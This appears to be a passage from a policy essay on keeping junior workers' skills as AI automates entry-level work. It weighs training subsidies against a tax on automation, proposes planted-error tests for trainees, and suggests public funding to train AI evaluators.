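No trial appears to have shown that any of these remedies makes people better at catching AI's mistakes over the long term. Researchers have instead tested whether tutors protect exam scores, whether conversations raise sales and whether simulators make people better at procedures. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, found that few studies of clinicians working with AI mentioned the loss of skill, and that none had systematically tracked it over time. Planting errors is the most direct way to train people to catch AI's mistakes, but there is better evidence that people keep what they learn from protected time with seniors.

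### What governments could pay for

Governments could subsidise training that employers have too little reason to provide. If the payments engineer's company expects to recover $60,000 of the extra $100,000 a year that she costs, a subsidy of $40,000 a year would cover the rest. But if the company hires ten juniors and would have hired eight anyway, the government pays $400,000 a year for two additional juniors, or $200,000 a year each.

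A tax on entry-level automation would avoid that expense. In Ide's model, experts may automate more than is good for society when juniors can't pay for their training, which is a reason to consider such a tax. In the payments example, though, the AI tool costs $20,000 a year, so a tax would have to triple its price to match the subsidy's effect. Senior engineers use the same tool, and if the tax made them less productive with AI, it would lower the value of becoming a senior and weaken the employer's reason to train one. Tax officials would also struggle to distinguish training from automation when an assistant explains a bug to a junior and then fixes it.

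Both policies could preserve jobs that teach little. A subsidy for each apprentice would have paid supermarkets to keep young butchers on the wrapping machine, and a tax might have discouraged them from automating the wrapping.

Governments could reduce this problem by paying part of the subsidy only when a trainee passes an independent test, such as finding planted errors without AI. Employers would then have a reason to care what juniors learn, but also a reason to teach only the kinds of error in the test. Examiners would have to keep changing the test, and writing good tests takes experts, who are in short supply.

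Public money would go furthest in the small field of AI evaluation. If training one evaluator cost $150,000 a year, a government could support 100 trainees for $15 million a year, a large addition to a field of roughly 600 technical safety researchers. The money would also have to pay for senior researchers' time, because organisations in the field already say they have too few people to supervise beginners. A government has less reason than a company to worry that the people it trains will leave. If an evaluator moves from a public institute to a private testing group, the public still benefits from her training, though it may not if she leaves to help build more capable models.
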